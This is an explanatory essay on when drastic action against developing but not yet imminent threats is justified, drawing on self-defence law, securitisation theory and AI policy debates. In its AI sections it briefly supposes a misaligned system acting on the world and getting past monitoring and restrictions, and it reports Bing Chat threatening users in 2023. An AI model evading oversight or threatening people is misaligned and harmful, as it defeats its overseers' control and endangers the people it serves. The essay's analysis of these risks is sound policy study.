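# Governing threats that are developing but not yet imminent, such as emerging dangerous AI capabilities

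## What makes a threat developing rather than imminent

A threat is developing when its causes are building up but it is uncertain when the harm will occur, and often whether it will occur at all. A threat is imminent when the harm is about to occur. Examples of developing threats include a warming climate, a rival state's weapons programme and a crack spreading through a dam. Many researchers and officials add artificial intelligence (AI), because AI systems keep getting better at tasks that could contribute to severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks. The difference matters because law and ordinary morality usually allow people to do more against an imminent threat. For example, a person may hit an assailant who is about to punch them, but not a neighbour who seems likely to turn violent next year.

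The UK government makes a similar distinction. Its National Risk Register covers the country's most serious acute risks. In 2025 it published the *Chronic risks analysis*, its first separate assessment of medium- and long-term risks. The 26 risks it covers include climate change, biodiversity loss and the impacts of the use and capability of AI. Classifying a risk as chronic identifies it as slow, but doesn't determine when anyone should act on it or how drastic that action may be.

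### Five things inside one word

A common view is that drastic action may begin once a threat is imminent, but "imminent" has more than one meaning. In *The Problem of Imminence in an Uncertain World*, Lubell (2014) looked for a legal definition in the law of self-defence, found none, and compared three dictionaries. In Oxford's definition, an imminent event is "about to happen". In Cambridge's, it may be only "likely". Merriam-Webster's definition is "ready to take place", which leaves both the date and the outcome open, since a missile can stand ready in its silo for forty years.

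Talk of imminence conflates at least five things: how likely the harm is, how large it would be, how soon it would come, how certain anyone can be about all this, and the last effective moment, which is the latest time at which action can still prevent the harm. The last effective moment is easy to overlook because it depends on the remedy as much as on the danger.

Suppose a dam above a town will fail in ten weeks and takes eight weeks to repair. The flood is not near in the ordinary sense, but the repair crew has to start within two weeks to prevent it. After that, nobody can stop the flood, even though it is still up to eight weeks away.

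Each remedy has its own deadline for starting. If evacuation takes three days, the town can still save the people until well into week ten, even if it lost the chance to save the houses in week two. A faster repair method, say one that takes five weeks, would move the deadline for starting repairs from week two to week five, even though the flood would arrive at the same time.

The other components can vary while the dates stay fixed. The valley below might hold a city or a few sheep, and the chance of failure might be 30% instead of 100%. Two engineers might also both estimate 30%, one because she has the records of several hundred similar dams, the other because he saw some muddy water and guessed. His estimate is far less certain. Another week of inspection could easily change it, so he has more to gain from waiting, if the dam can safely be left for a week.

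Uncertainty about the date is harder to deal with. If the dam could fail anywhere between week nine and week twenty, a crew that wants to be sure of finishing in time has to start within one week, even though the flood will probably come after week ten. If the dam could fail as early as week seven, it may already be too late, and nobody in the town can know whether it is.

Dam safety planners treat several of these questions separately. A fact sheet from the Association of State Dam Safety Officials, an American body, advises emergency planners to consider foreseeability, degree of harm and preventability under separate headings. FEMA's *Emergency Action Plan Template*, a model plan from the US federal emergency agency, distinguishes a "potential failure", where a dangerous situation is developing but there is reasonable time for analysis, from an "imminent failure", where the dam is already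 giving way. The owner orders an evacuation on finding that no time remains for corrective measures. In this plan, the imminent stage is roughly where prevention ends and rescue begins, whereas in the law of self-defence, imminence is usually where forcible prevention may begin. A self-defence rule that used the dam engineers' definition would permit force only when it was too late to prevent the harm.

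Courts and governments have stretched the word "imminent" in different directions. In 1997 the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, ruled on a case between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube. It accepted that a peril far in the future might count as imminent if its arrival is certain and inevitable. Lubell doubts that this reasoning applies to war. The court was considering an environmental danger that scientists could assess, and did not have to guess what a foreign government would decide to do.

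The British lawyer Daniel Bethlehem proposed a looser test in 2012 for attacks by armed groups such as terrorists. *Reconceptualising the right of self-defence against 'imminent' armed attacks* (O'Meara, 2022) recounts that the United Kingdom, the United States and Australia have all adopted it. The test lists the immediacy of the threat, the probability of an attack, its likely scale, whether it belongs to a continuing pattern of attacks, and whether later opportunities for effective defence are likely. Four of these factors match the timing, likelihood, size and last effective moment in the dam example. But the test does not rank them, and scholars have complained that nobody can tell how to weigh them against one another. A government could call an attack imminent because it is close, because it would be enormous, or because the chance to stop it is running out, and listeners might not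 know which it meant.

Using one word is still reasonable because the components often move together in practice. Lubell points out that few things can still change when an attack is hours or days away. Over three years, governments may fall, talks may succeed, or the forecast may turn out wrong. Nearness in time is therefore a rough test of certainty, though it works badly for the dam, where the harm is both distant and assured.

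A state may also require less certainty before acting when the potential harm is greater. Lubell imagines a state that would normally strike first only if it were 95% certain of an attack, but would accept 80% if the attack might be nuclear. Lowering the threshold reduces missed threats but increases false alarms, and reducing both requires better information.

### Pre-emption, prevention and precaution

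Pre-emption, prevention and precaution all describe action taken before harm occurs, but writers use the terms loosely enough to cause confusion. Here, pre-emption means action against an attack or harm that is about to occur. Prevention means action against a threat that is expected to grow but is not yet imminent. Precaution means action against a plausible serious harm without waiting for proof that it will occur.

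At the dam, opening the sluices as the wall starts to bulge would be pre-emption, and the eight-week repair is prevention. Precaution would be keeping the reservoir half empty while engineers investigated a mere suspicion that a certain kind of concrete weakens with age. Prevention differs from pre-emption mainly in timing. Precaution requires less proof than either, and it can be directed at harms near or far. It is a concept from environmental and safety regulation, where the usual instruments are permits, tests and bans, while pre-emption and prevention are terms associated with war.

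The standard military examples both involve Israel. In 1967, it attacked Egypt's air force after Egypt had massed troops on the border and closed the Straits of Tiran to shipping. The attack drew little criticism at the United Nations. In 1981, Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor before the reactor was working, and this drew a great deal of criticism there. Deeks (2015), in *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, attributes part of the difference to timing, since other states did not believe that Iraq's programme yet amounted to a tangible threat to use force.

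Deeks uses the terms a little differently. She calls force "anticipatory" when it is used against an imminent attack, "pre-emptive" against a course of action that will shortly turn into an attack, and "preventive" against a serious future threat whose time and place are unclear. O'Meara uses "anticipatory" as the umbrella term and "pre-emptive" for force against imminent attacks, which is the sense used here. The 2002 US National Security Strategy added to the confusion by calling its policy pre-emption while reserving a right to act even if the time and place of the enemy's attack remained uncertain. That policy is prevention under O'Meara's definitions and the ones given above.

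### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

To apply these distinctions, somebody has to declare that a danger justifies unusual measures, and other people have to go along. In the 1990s, a group of security scholars around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, known as the Copenhagen School after the institute where they worked, described this process, which they called securitisation. It means presenting an issue as a threat to the survival of something valued, so as to justify measures that would normally be unacceptable. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) sets out the model as it appeared in the school's main book, from 1998, and the dam can illustrate it.

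The process begins with a securitising actor, usually someone in authority, such as the governor of the province. The governor claims that the dam is an existential threat to the town and its inhabitants, meaning that they will not survive unless people act at once. The town and its inhabitants are the referent object, which must have a recognised claim to survival. The governor then has to persuade an audience, perhaps the provincial assembly or the voters. Until the audience agrees, the governor has made only a "securitising move". Once it agrees, the governor can take extraordinary measures, such as seizing cement from private yards, ignoring the rules on public contracts and ordering families out of their homes.

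The assembly could instead have held hearings and put the repair into next year's budget. That would be politicisation, which means dealing with an issue through ordinary laws, budgets and debate. The condition of the dam is the same in both cases. Critical Legal Thinking makes the same point with traffic accidents, which kill many more people each year than terrorists do. Societies accept the accidents as a fact of life, while terrorism has served to justify mass surveillance and wars.

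In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver treats the word "security" as a speech act, meaning that saying it does something, as making a promise or a bet does. An official who uses the word claims a special right to block a development by whatever means are necessary. Wæver was uneasy about this because people in power can always try to securitise an issue to gain control of it, and he doubted that treating problems such as environmental damage as security issues would help.

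The weakest part of the model is its account of the audience. The review article *‘Securitization’ revisited* reports that critics found the school's account of acceptance badly underspecified, and that Wæver conceded the term needed a better definition. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the British prime minister Tony Blair failed to win over the public but obtained Parliament's formal agreement. Whether the threat had then been "accepted" depends on whose acceptance counts. The model was also never meant for judging whether a threat is real or whether the measures are right, a gap that the security scholar Rita Floyd later tried to fill with a theory of just securitisation. The audience is a particular obstacle for developing threats, because the governor has to convince people who cannot yet see the danger.

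### Why an AI capability is not yet a threat

Developers and officials can usually test AI only for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Such a capability is not by itself a threat. Lawyers draw a similar distinction when assessing threats between states. Deeks reports that those who defend early military action generally require an adversary to have both the capacity and the intent to attack. An army on its own proves only the capacity. The UK Government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, whose forecast period has passed, likewise attributed much of the danger to the people using the technology. It predicted that AI would enhance what threat actors could already do, and would amplify existing risks more than it created new ones.

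A model might guide a novice through making a dangerous virus better than textbooks and the internet could. Evaluators call this improvement over other available means "uplift". For anyone to come to harm, someone who wants to do harm must also have access to the model, a laboratory, materials and a lot of patience. Outsiders have no access while the developer keeps the model for internal use, but they gain it once the developer offers accounts to the public, even though the model still runs on the developer's own machines. The safeguards must also be missing or fail, whether these are filters that block dangerous answers, staff who watch for suspicious accounts, or suppliers who check orders for genetic material.

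A misaligned system, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could cause harm without a malicious human directing it. It would still need some means of acting on the world, such as control of other computers, and would still have to get past any monitoring and restrictions around it.

Because all the conditions must hold together, their probabilities multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model already has the capability, and that access, a willing and competent user, and a failure of safeguards each have a one-in-ten chance, given that the earlier conditions hold. The chance of harm is then one in a thousand. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, anyone can run it and strip out its protections. Access and the failure of safeguards become close to certain, and the chance of harm rises to about one in ten, even though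 the capability has not changed.

A worrying test result does not show that anyone is about to be hurt, and a developer who controls access to the model has time to add protection. But nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public or stolen. Any measure that relies on controlling access therefore works only if it is taken before the release or theft, when there may be no attacker, plan or date. This is one reason some developers have adopted capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, at which stronger safeguards are required.

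People can agree on all of this and still disagree about when to act. Five positions recur in the law of self-defence, safety regulation, security studies and AI policy:

- Wait until the threat is imminent, in the strict sense that international lawyers take from the Caroline test of the 1840s, before using force or other drastic measures.
- Act before the last effective moment passes, even if the harm itself is still a long way off.
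- Treat a present risk of grave harm as reason enough to act now, however distant or unproven the harm may be.
- Keep developing threats in ordinary politics, and refuse the emergency powers that come with talk of survival.
- Decide in advance which findings will trigger which measures, so that nobody has to settle what counts as imminent in the middle of a crisis.

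## The case for waiting until a threat is imminent

People who hold the strict view accept that some threats build up for years, but they dispute how much a defender may do during that time. In their view, until an attack is about to occur, a threatened person should call the police or leave, and a threatened state should negotiate, strengthen its defences or go to the United Nations Security Council. A defender may use force only when these options have run out. The view belongs to the law of self-defence, and lawyers usually trace its modern wording to the burning of an American steamship in 1837.

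### The Caroline affair

In December 1837, rebels fighting the government of British-ruled Canada had a camp near the Niagara River. An American steamer, the Caroline, had brought them supplies and arms. On the night of the 29th, Canadian militia crossed to the American shore, set fire to the ship and untied it, and the current carried it over Niagara Falls. Probably one American died, according to *The 'Caroline' Affair in the Evolving International Law of Self-Defense* (Waxman, 2018), a review of a history by the Canadian law professor Craig Forcese.

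The two governments argued about the raid for almost five years and came close to war several times. Britain's defence was that the United States could not or would not stop the rebels' American supporters. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, replied in a letter of 24 April 1841 that Britain would have to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". It would also have to show that its forces had done "nothing unreasonable or excessive". Webster quoted the test again on 6 August 1842, in a letter to the British envoy, Lord Ashburton. Ashburton accepted it as a statement of the law, and the two men agreed to disagree about the facts.

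Scholars still disagree about whether the raid met Webster's test. *The Merits of the Case*, a chapter of Forcese's book, cites a historian who thought it hardly did, but adds that many scholars, then and now, believe it did.

The raid is also an odd source for a rule about attacks that have not yet happened. Weeks earlier, the insurgents had occupied Canadian territory and used it to shell the mainland and ships on the river. Forcese therefore sees the raid as an attempt to weaken an attack already under way. Waxman agrees, and admits he got this wrong in his earlier descriptions. Webster's formula may still be a good rule, but its authority comes from the people who adopted it later.

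Lubell lists several of them. The Nuremberg tribunal used the formula to reject the claim that Germany had invaded Norway in self-defence. It found that Germany was at most trying to prevent an Allied occupation at some future date, not to forestall an imminent landing. Britain echoed Webster's words in 1981 when it condemned Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor. In 2004, a panel advising the UN Secretary-General accepted force against an imminent attack if nothing else would deflect it and the response was proportionate. Its example of a threat that was not imminent was a state acquiring the capability to make nuclear weapons, even with allegedly hostile intent.

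Some lawyers are stricter than Webster because they read Article 51 of the UN Charter literally. It preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", so on their reading an imminent attack is not enough. Most lawyers who allow a state to strike first require the attack to be close in time and also specific and identifiable, meaning that somebody is actually preparing it.

### Reasons to wait

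One reason to wait is that predictions improve as the event gets closer. In *Defending Imminence* (2004), the American legal scholar Kimberly Ferzan quotes another criminal lawyer, Joshua Dressler, who makes a version of this argument. He says that people are harder to predict than funnel clouds, the beginnings of tornadoes, because people can choose, and that the risk of error "rises dangerously" when someone forecasts an attack that is still far off.

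The threatening party may also decide not to attack. Many intentions are conditional, and a person who plans a killing can abandon the plan up to the last second, in which case nobody dies if the defender has waited.

But waiting puts the defender at risk. Robinson, another criminal law scholar, imagines a kidnapper who announces that he will kill his captive in a week. He brings food each morning, which gives the captive a daily chance to kill him and escape. Robinson concedes that if the captive waits, the kidnapper might change his mind and both might live. The kidnapper might also decide to kill him a day early. Robinson concludes that the captive may act as early as an effective defence requires.

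A third argument, made by Bakircioglu in *The Right to Self-Defence in National and International Law* (2009), is that people may use private force only where institutions cannot protect them. Citizens have given up the use of force to the state, and states have largely given it up to the Security Council. These bodies have time to step in while an attack is still distant, but they usually don't have time once it is imminent, so the right to use force returns to the person or country under threat.

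This argument is weaker where the institutions do not work. Judy Norman of North Carolina endured some twenty years of extreme violence from her husband, who had threatened to kill her. She tried to leave several times, and each time he found her and beat her. One day her mother called the sheriff's department, and nobody came. That night Norman shot and killed her husband while he slept. In 1989, the state's supreme court held that the jury did not need to consider self-defence, because the harm was not imminent. Countries can face a similar problem, since the UN Security Council may ignore an obvious threat for political reasons.

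Finally, a strict rule is harder to abuse. Fletcher (2002) wrote in *How Would the Bush Administration's Claims of Self-Defense* that self-defence "comes readily to the lips of the paranoid", and pointed out that Timothy McVeigh, the Oklahoma City bomber, thought he was defending the Constitution. The international lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell, whom Ferzan quotes, warned that a right to strike early would give Pakistan a legal justification for attacking India, and North Korea one for attacking South Korea. Outsiders can often see whether an army is massing at a border, but it is harder for them to check a government's fears about what a rival will do in five years.

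The strict rule limits abuse only if governments keep to the ordinary meaning of "imminent", and some have widened it. Critics of the rule add that courts could also ask whether a defender reasonably believed force was necessary. That test is also objective, but it gives a government more room to argue.

### Imminence as a mark of aggression

So far, imminence has mattered mainly as evidence that force is necessary. If that were its only purpose, a defender who could prove necessity another way would have no reason to wait. Many criminal lawyers accept this conclusion. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, the test is whether force is "immediately necessary", and the attack need not be imminent.

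Ferzan thinks this is a mistake about the nature of self-defence. In her view, self-defence is a limited right to respond to aggression, and aggression requires an act. Imminence marks the point at which someone moves from having hostile thoughts or dangerous weapons to committing that act. Necessity then limits how the defender may respond, but it cannot create the right to respond.

She illustrates this with two friends who both carry guns, one of whom is having an affair with the other's wife. He expects the wife to confess eventually, and he knows that her husband is jealous and much quicker on the draw. His only chance of surviving may be to shoot the husband now. But the husband has done nothing, intends no harm and does not know about the affair. If necessity were enough, killing him would count as self-defence.

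Ferzan compares this with an English case from 1884, in which shipwrecked sailors killed and ate a dying cabin boy. They said they had to do it to survive, but the court treated it as murder because the boy was not threatening anyone.

She also asks you to suppose there is a 30% chance that someone will try to kill you, and a 70% chance that you can stop him if you act today. Later, the chance of an attack will rise to 70%, but your chance of stopping it will fall to 30%. Under a rule that allows you to act as early as an effective defence requires, you may kill him today, even though there is a 70% chance that he would never have attacked. Such a rule makes you safer by making him less safe, before he has done anything.

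If a weapons build-up alone justified force, two hostile states that were both arming could each attack the other in self-defence, and nobody could tell the aggressor from the defender.

Ferzan does not defend a strict time limit, however. In another example, taken from the legal scholar Robert Schopp, two hikers are crossing a desert. One has repeatedly tried to kill the other and is now walking ahead with a box of rat poison, vowing to poison the next water hole. Ferzan says the injured hiker behind him may shoot, even though any death from thirst or poison is some way off, and she concedes that the imminence requirement is sometimes too restrictive. She would also have allowed Judy Norman to use deadly force, arguing that a woman who cannot escape is a hostage and that her captivity is a continuing attack. Her argument therefore supports waiting for an aggressive act, which usually comes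 shortly before the harm but can come much earlier.

### When force is the only way to be safe

Allhoff (2019) objects in *Self-Defense Without Imminence* that requiring imminence in addition to necessity makes a difference only when force is necessary but the attack is not imminent. In such a case, the requirement forbids the defender's only means of staying alive.

Real cases of this kind are hard to find, so Allhoff invents some. In one, Carl and Denise work on a space station, and each has vowed to kill the other. While Carl is outside making repairs, Denise sets out to disconnect his tether. If she succeeds, he will drift away with two days of life support and no chance of rescue. Carl has a pistol, but because his death would be two days off, a law like Illinois's, which allows deadly force to prevent "imminent death or great bodily harm", would not clearly permit him to shoot her.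 Allhoff thinks it is obviously permissible for Carl to shoot.

One could reply that the attack is imminent even though the death is not, because Denise is about to release the tether. Allhoff calls this reading plausible but does not prefer it. The example also does little to weaken Ferzan's position, since Denise is already committing an aggressive act.

Allhoff's military example is a harder test of her position. A country learns that terrorists are training at a remote camp. They won't be ready to attack for ten years, but the camp closes tomorrow, and they will then disappear into the population. A drone can destroy the camp tonight. Allhoff stipulates that diplomacy and police work will fail and that nobody will have a change of heart. On those assumptions, he would allow the strike.

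Allhoff also answers the example of the jealous husband. He argues that in real life the friend could move away or ask the police for protection, so killing would not be necessary. He accepts that the friend may shoot if that were the only way to survive. Here he and Ferzan disagree about whether an innocent person's future reaction can make that person a legitimate target.

Allhoff concedes that the best defence of the imminence rule is practical: it is a stopgap that prevents people from claiming necessity too readily. This matters because real defenders can be wrong about whether they need to kill. Suppose 100 people each believe that they must kill someone now or die later, and only ten are right. A rule that lets all of them shoot saves ten innocent people and kills ninety others who would never have attacked. If ninety were right, more innocent people would die under the strict rule.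 The choice of policy therefore depends mainly on how often such beliefs are correct, which we cannot learn from Allhoff's examples because he stipulates that the defenders are right.

Bakircioglu also argues that imminence is more than a stand-in for necessity, because it determines who may judge whether force is necessary. Before an attack is imminent, on his account, the police, a court or the Security Council should make that judgment. A person who acts without them has bypassed a neutral judge, even if he was right about the danger. Allhoff can reply that some defenders have no neutral judge to turn to, as Norman's case suggests.

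### Waiting for evidence about AI

Not all of these arguments apply to AI. A law that restricts a developer doesn't kill anyone, so it needs less justification than a shooting or an air strike. Ferzan's requirement of aggression doesn't apply either, just as an official can order a dam owner to make repairs without showing that the owner has attacked anyone. But people can still act on bad predictions or exaggerate a danger for their own ends.

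In AI policy, the counterpart of the strict view is to demand evidence before imposing restrictions. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes several examples before arguing against them. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California opposed SB 1047, a state bill on advanced AI models, because they saw little scientific evidence that such models would cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. The investor Martin Casado argued that governments should create new rules only once they understand AI's "marginal risk", the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems.

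These demands differ in how long they make people wait. If a legislature requires demonstrated harm, it can't act until someone has been hurt. If it requires a measured increase in risk, researchers can supply the evidence earlier by testing how much uplift a model gives its users. That could happen before the developer releases the model, if someone runs the tests and publishes the results.

Some sceptics think that the most extreme dangers do not deserve this attention. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) responds to predictions that superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, will destroy humanity or make it obsolete. Those predictions rest on a chain of events in which AI rapidly improves itself, becomes superintelligent and pursues lethal aims. El Louadi argues that nobody has observed any link in this chain in the sixty years since the mathematician I. J. Good proposed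 its first step. He wants governments to focus on harms he considers observable, such as job losses, bias and the concentration of computing power in a few companies. He thinks talk of extinction diverts money and attention from these harms. He also extends the argument about abuse from governments to companies, since he thinks such talk helps the dominant firms present themselves as the only credible guardians of safety.

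He is more confident than his evidence warrants. He reports that models' annual gains on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while research spending rose almost fivefold. But gains on any exam shrink as scores approach the maximum, so the decline does not show that progress was slowing. His figures also end in 2025, and the field has moved quickly since. Nor does he keep clearly to his own distinction between observable and speculative risks, since he counts as "observable" the claim that more than 300 million jobs are "at risk", which is a forecast.

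It is also unclear how much reassurance a clean safety record provides. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before the 1986 disaster, and that this record helped lead engineers to neglect warnings. Past safety is good evidence if conditions stay the same, but much weaker evidence about a new model that can do things its predecessors could not.

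Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors made a more moderate case in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024). They argued that the risks used to justify "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard of evidence. They proposed four milestones: a classification of risks, research on how much AI adds to each, a classification of possible policies, and a plan matching policies to different conditions. Bommasani and another group of co-authors returned to the subject in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in 2025.

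Casper and colleagues agree that policy needs evidence, but they argue that too high a standard of evidence can prevent anyone from collecting it. Suppose a legislature refuses to make companies report dangerous incidents because it has seen no evidence of such incidents. It may have seen none because companies do not have to report them. In February 2023, for example, users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes became aggressive and threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them, so outside researchers could not learn from its mistakes.

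Other gaps in the evidence support the same conclusion. Researchers can easily measure whether a model makes openly prejudiced statements, but subtler bias is harder to detect, and the wider effects on society are harder still. Much of the research also comes from companies that regulation would affect, or from academics those companies have funded. Casper and colleagues compare recent calls for more evidence with those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence".

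This comparison shows that people can misuse a demand for evidence, but not that a particular demand is wrong. Critics also complain that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had industry ties that it did not disclose. Readers should have known about those ties, but the ties do not refute the argument. The criticism of the milestones is more damaging. Casper and colleagues note that a detailed classification of AI risks already existed when the article appeared. If nobody can say whether a milestone has been met, opponents of regulation can always claim that it has not.

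The two groups disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Bommasani and his co-authors also called for incident reporting, evaluation and monitoring, although Casper and colleagues say that Bommasani's group did not specify what regulators should do about any of these. Casper and colleagues want governments to start with rules that produce evidence, and they set out 15 goals for such rules. Both positions allow a low standard of evidence for requiring a company to disclose information and a high one for banning its product. Criminal law already works this way, since the police can search a house on weaker evidence than a court needs to convict its owner.

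Even a good reporting rule may produce evidence too late, for example if it reveals that criminals are misusing a model whose weights are already public.

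## The case for acting before the last chance to prevent harm is lost

Critics of the strict rule generally give some weight to how far off the harm is, but more to whether a later defence would still work. They think a defender may act as the last effective moment approaches, even if the harm is months or years away. The simplest case is Allhoff's terrorist camp, which closes tomorrow, ending the chance to prevent an attack that is ten years off. Governments seldom have such good information, and since 2002 several have tried to set out what they may do without it.

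### The 2002 doctrine

A year after the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush issued a new National Security Strategy. In its introduction, he promised to act against emerging threats "before they are fully formed". The chapter on weapons of mass destruction, *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, gives the reasoning. Lawyers had usually tied pre-emption to an imminent threat, and had looked for a visible mobilisation of armies, navies and air forces. The Bush administration wanted to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" because terrorists, or what it called rogue states, could hide a weapon, deliver it covertly and use it without warning. A defender who waited for troops to gather at the border might see no sign of an attack before it happened.

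The administration also doubted that it could deter these enemies. The threat of retaliation had worked against a cautious Soviet Union, but the administration expected it to work less well against leaders who would gamble with their people's lives, and to have little effect on terrorists who wanted to die.

Hidden weapons are a problem for the strict rule, but the doctrine permitted more than was needed to solve it. The administration argued that a greater threat makes a more compelling case for action, even if the time and place of the attack are uncertain. The doctrine did not require a government to show that it would have no later chance to act, so a state could bomb a weapons programme that inspectors might have stopped two years later. In the chapter, the administration warned other nations not to use pre-emption as a pretext for aggression, but it gave no test for recognising one.

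O'Meara reports that almost all scholars denounced the idea of a right to preventive self-defence and that most states rejected it. These included Britain and the members of the Non-Aligned Movement, which represents more than half the world's states. CBS News' *Bush Reaffirms Strike-First Policy* reports that Bush still restated the policy in a later strategy, despite the difficult war in Iraq.

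### Bethlehem's factors

Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed a narrower approach in a 2012 article. It set out sixteen principles on self-defence against armed groups, based on detailed discussions with officials from several states. The eighth lists factors for deciding whether an attack is imminent.

Immediacy is the factor closest to the strict rule. It covers how soon the attack would come and what kind of attack it would be. Bethlehem treats it as only one of several factors, so an attack that is some way off may still count as imminent.

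On probability, Bethlehem would let a state act without specific evidence of where the attack will happen or what form it will take. The state needs a "reasonable and objective basis" for its conclusion, which he explains as a high degree of confidence drawn from credible information, though he does not put a figure on it. In 2017, the British Attorney General went further, saying that a state will not always know when the attack will come. O'Meara finds this troubling. A government that does not know when an attack will come will struggle to say when its last chance to stop it will pass.

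A pattern of past attacks serves mainly as evidence. A group that has already attacked five times has shown the will and the means to attack, so the state has less left to prove. But if a group's record makes its next attack imminent, that attack may stay imminent for as long as the group exists. The international lawyer Marc Weller called this "permanent imminence". O'Meara answers that the right to use force ends once a military campaign has weakened the group enough for the police to deal with what is left. He admits that it will be hard to say when that has happened.

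The factor of scale is ambiguous. It could mean that a state may act earlier, or on weaker evidence, when it expects a larger attack. It could also mean only that minor attacks do not justify self-defence. That was already the law, because the International Court of Justice allows self-defence only against the gravest uses of force.

The last factor is whether the state will have other opportunities to defend itself effectively. Under Bethlehem's wording, later opportunities count only if they are likely to cause "less serious collateral injury, loss, or damage", a detail that summaries often drop. Suppose a bomb-maker is alone on a desert road today and will be in a crowded city from tomorrow. The state could still kill him next week, but only by killing his neighbours too. Today may therefore be the time to act, even though the state will have another chance.

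Britain used this reasoning in August 2015, when one of its drones killed Reyaad Khan, a British citizen, in Syria. The government told the UN Security Council that he had been planning and directing imminent attacks on the United Kingdom. O'Meara thinks the government's case rested largely on the lack of any other reasonable way to stop him. The prime minister, David Cameron, spoke of "clear evidence", but the government did not produce it.

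In January 2020, an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Iraq. The Trump administration first said he was developing plans to attack American diplomats and soldiers. Trump later said the targets were four embassies. His defence secretary was among those who questioned whether any intelligence supported this.

Governments keep intelligence about an enemy's intentions secret, and a successful strike prevents the attack that would have best proved it was needed. Suzanne Raine, in *The rights and wrongs of self-defence* (Engelsberg Ideas), thinks this puts an almost unbearable weight on fragments of information about the plans of an enemy that may not have decided yet.

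She also gives an example of how easily a government can claim to have run out of chances. When Vladimir Putin announced the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, he invoked the UN Charter's article on self-defence and said that Russia had "not been left with any other opportunity" to protect its people.

### A distant peril that is certain

Bethlehem's factors let a state act against an uncertain attack if it is running out of chances to prevent the attack. In the Danube dams case, by contrast, the International Court of Justice was willing to call a distant peril imminent, but only if the peril was certain.

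Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams to generate electricity, control floods and improve navigation. In 1989, Hungary suspended its share of the work and then abandoned it, because it feared for its drinking water and wildlife. It pleaded a state of necessity, which can excuse a government for breaking an international obligation. Among other things, Hungary had to show that it was protecting an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril" and that stopping work was the only way to do so.

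The International Court of Justice readily accepted that the environment was an essential interest. But it held that fear of a possible peril was not enough, because imminence "goes far beyond the concept of 'possibility'".

The International Court of Justice's *Case concerning Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997) found that Hungary could not show that the peril was certain. Much of the damage Hungary feared would have come from slow natural processes whose effects were hard to assess. Some of it depended on the power plant's operating rules, which the two countries had not yet settled. The judges also thought that Hungary had other remedies. It could have regularly tipped gravel into the river to protect the bed from erosion, and purified river water for Budapest. These measures would have cost more, but the judges did not think that made them unavailable. Talks that might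 have changed the project were also still going on. The court found both countries in breach of their obligations.

In June 1989, a committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences reported that a trustworthy forecast would require at least five years of measurements after the Gabčíkovo works were complete. The judges took this as a sign that nobody had established the peril. For Hungary, it meant that proof would come only after the dam was built. A test that requires certainty never permits action in time to prevent this kind of harm, which becomes certain only after it is too late.

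But the judges had a good reason to be strict. Hungary had made a promise to its neighbour, and almost any large project carries some uncertain long-term risk. If such risks were enough to excuse a broken promise, states could abandon most treaties about dams, mines or power stations.

### Necessity under another name

O'Meara calls approaches like Bethlehem's "contextual imminence" and argues that they restate the old requirement of necessity. Under that requirement, force must be the only reasonable way to stop an attack. A government is judging whether that is so when it considers how close, likely and grave the attack is, and what other chances it will have to stop it. O'Meara points out that even Webster, in the Caroline correspondence, used "instant, overwhelming" to describe the necessity of self-defence, not the attack.

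Suppose diplomacy could still stop an attack due tomorrow. Lubell would say the attack is imminent but force is unnecessary, while O'Meara would say the attack is not truly imminent. Both would forbid using force, so O'Meara suggests lawyers could drop the word "imminent".

The legal scholar Victor Kattan feared that Bethlehem's principles would bring back preventive self-defence "through the back door". O'Meara thinks the requirement of necessity reduces this danger, for two reasons. First, the further off an attack is, the harder it is to prove that nothing peaceful would stop it. Second, he requires a positively identified future attack, so hostile speeches or a weapons programme are not enough, however dangerous they are.

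Thomas Oakley, a retired US military lawyer who works at West Point, also wants to replace imminence with necessity, but his rule is much more permissive. In the Lieber Institute's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* (2026), he sets three conditions for using force. An adversary must have threatened or committed an armed attack, or something tantamount to one. The alternatives must have failed or be impracticable. Competent intelligence must indicate that force is needed now.

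Oakley reads his condition about an armed attack more broadly than its strict wording suggests. If a state is building an arsenal that could threaten another's existence, and has the intent and ability to use it, he thinks this "begins to satisfy" the condition. He would allow a strike to stop an adversary from reaching "strategic immunity", the point at which attacking it would do too much harm. He accepts that this is preventive self-defence and thinks it has real legal weight.

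Oakley draws support from the Israeli lawyer Yoram Dinstein, who held that a state may intercept an attack once its enemy has committed to it in an apparently irrevocable way. This reasoning fits a fleet that has sailed with orders to attack, but it fits an arsenal less well because a state can build weapons and never use them. Replacing "imminent" with "necessary" therefore does not settle the main dispute. O'Meara asks whether force is necessary to stop an attack, while Oakley also asks whether it is necessary to stop an enemy from becoming too strong to attack.

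In 2020, Nabulsi proposed replacing imminence with sufficient risk. Such a test could make governments more open about how they weigh the likelihood of harm against its scale. A 1% chance of losing a million people and a 50% chance of losing 20,000 both come to 10,000 expected deaths, and a government would have to say whether it treats them alike.

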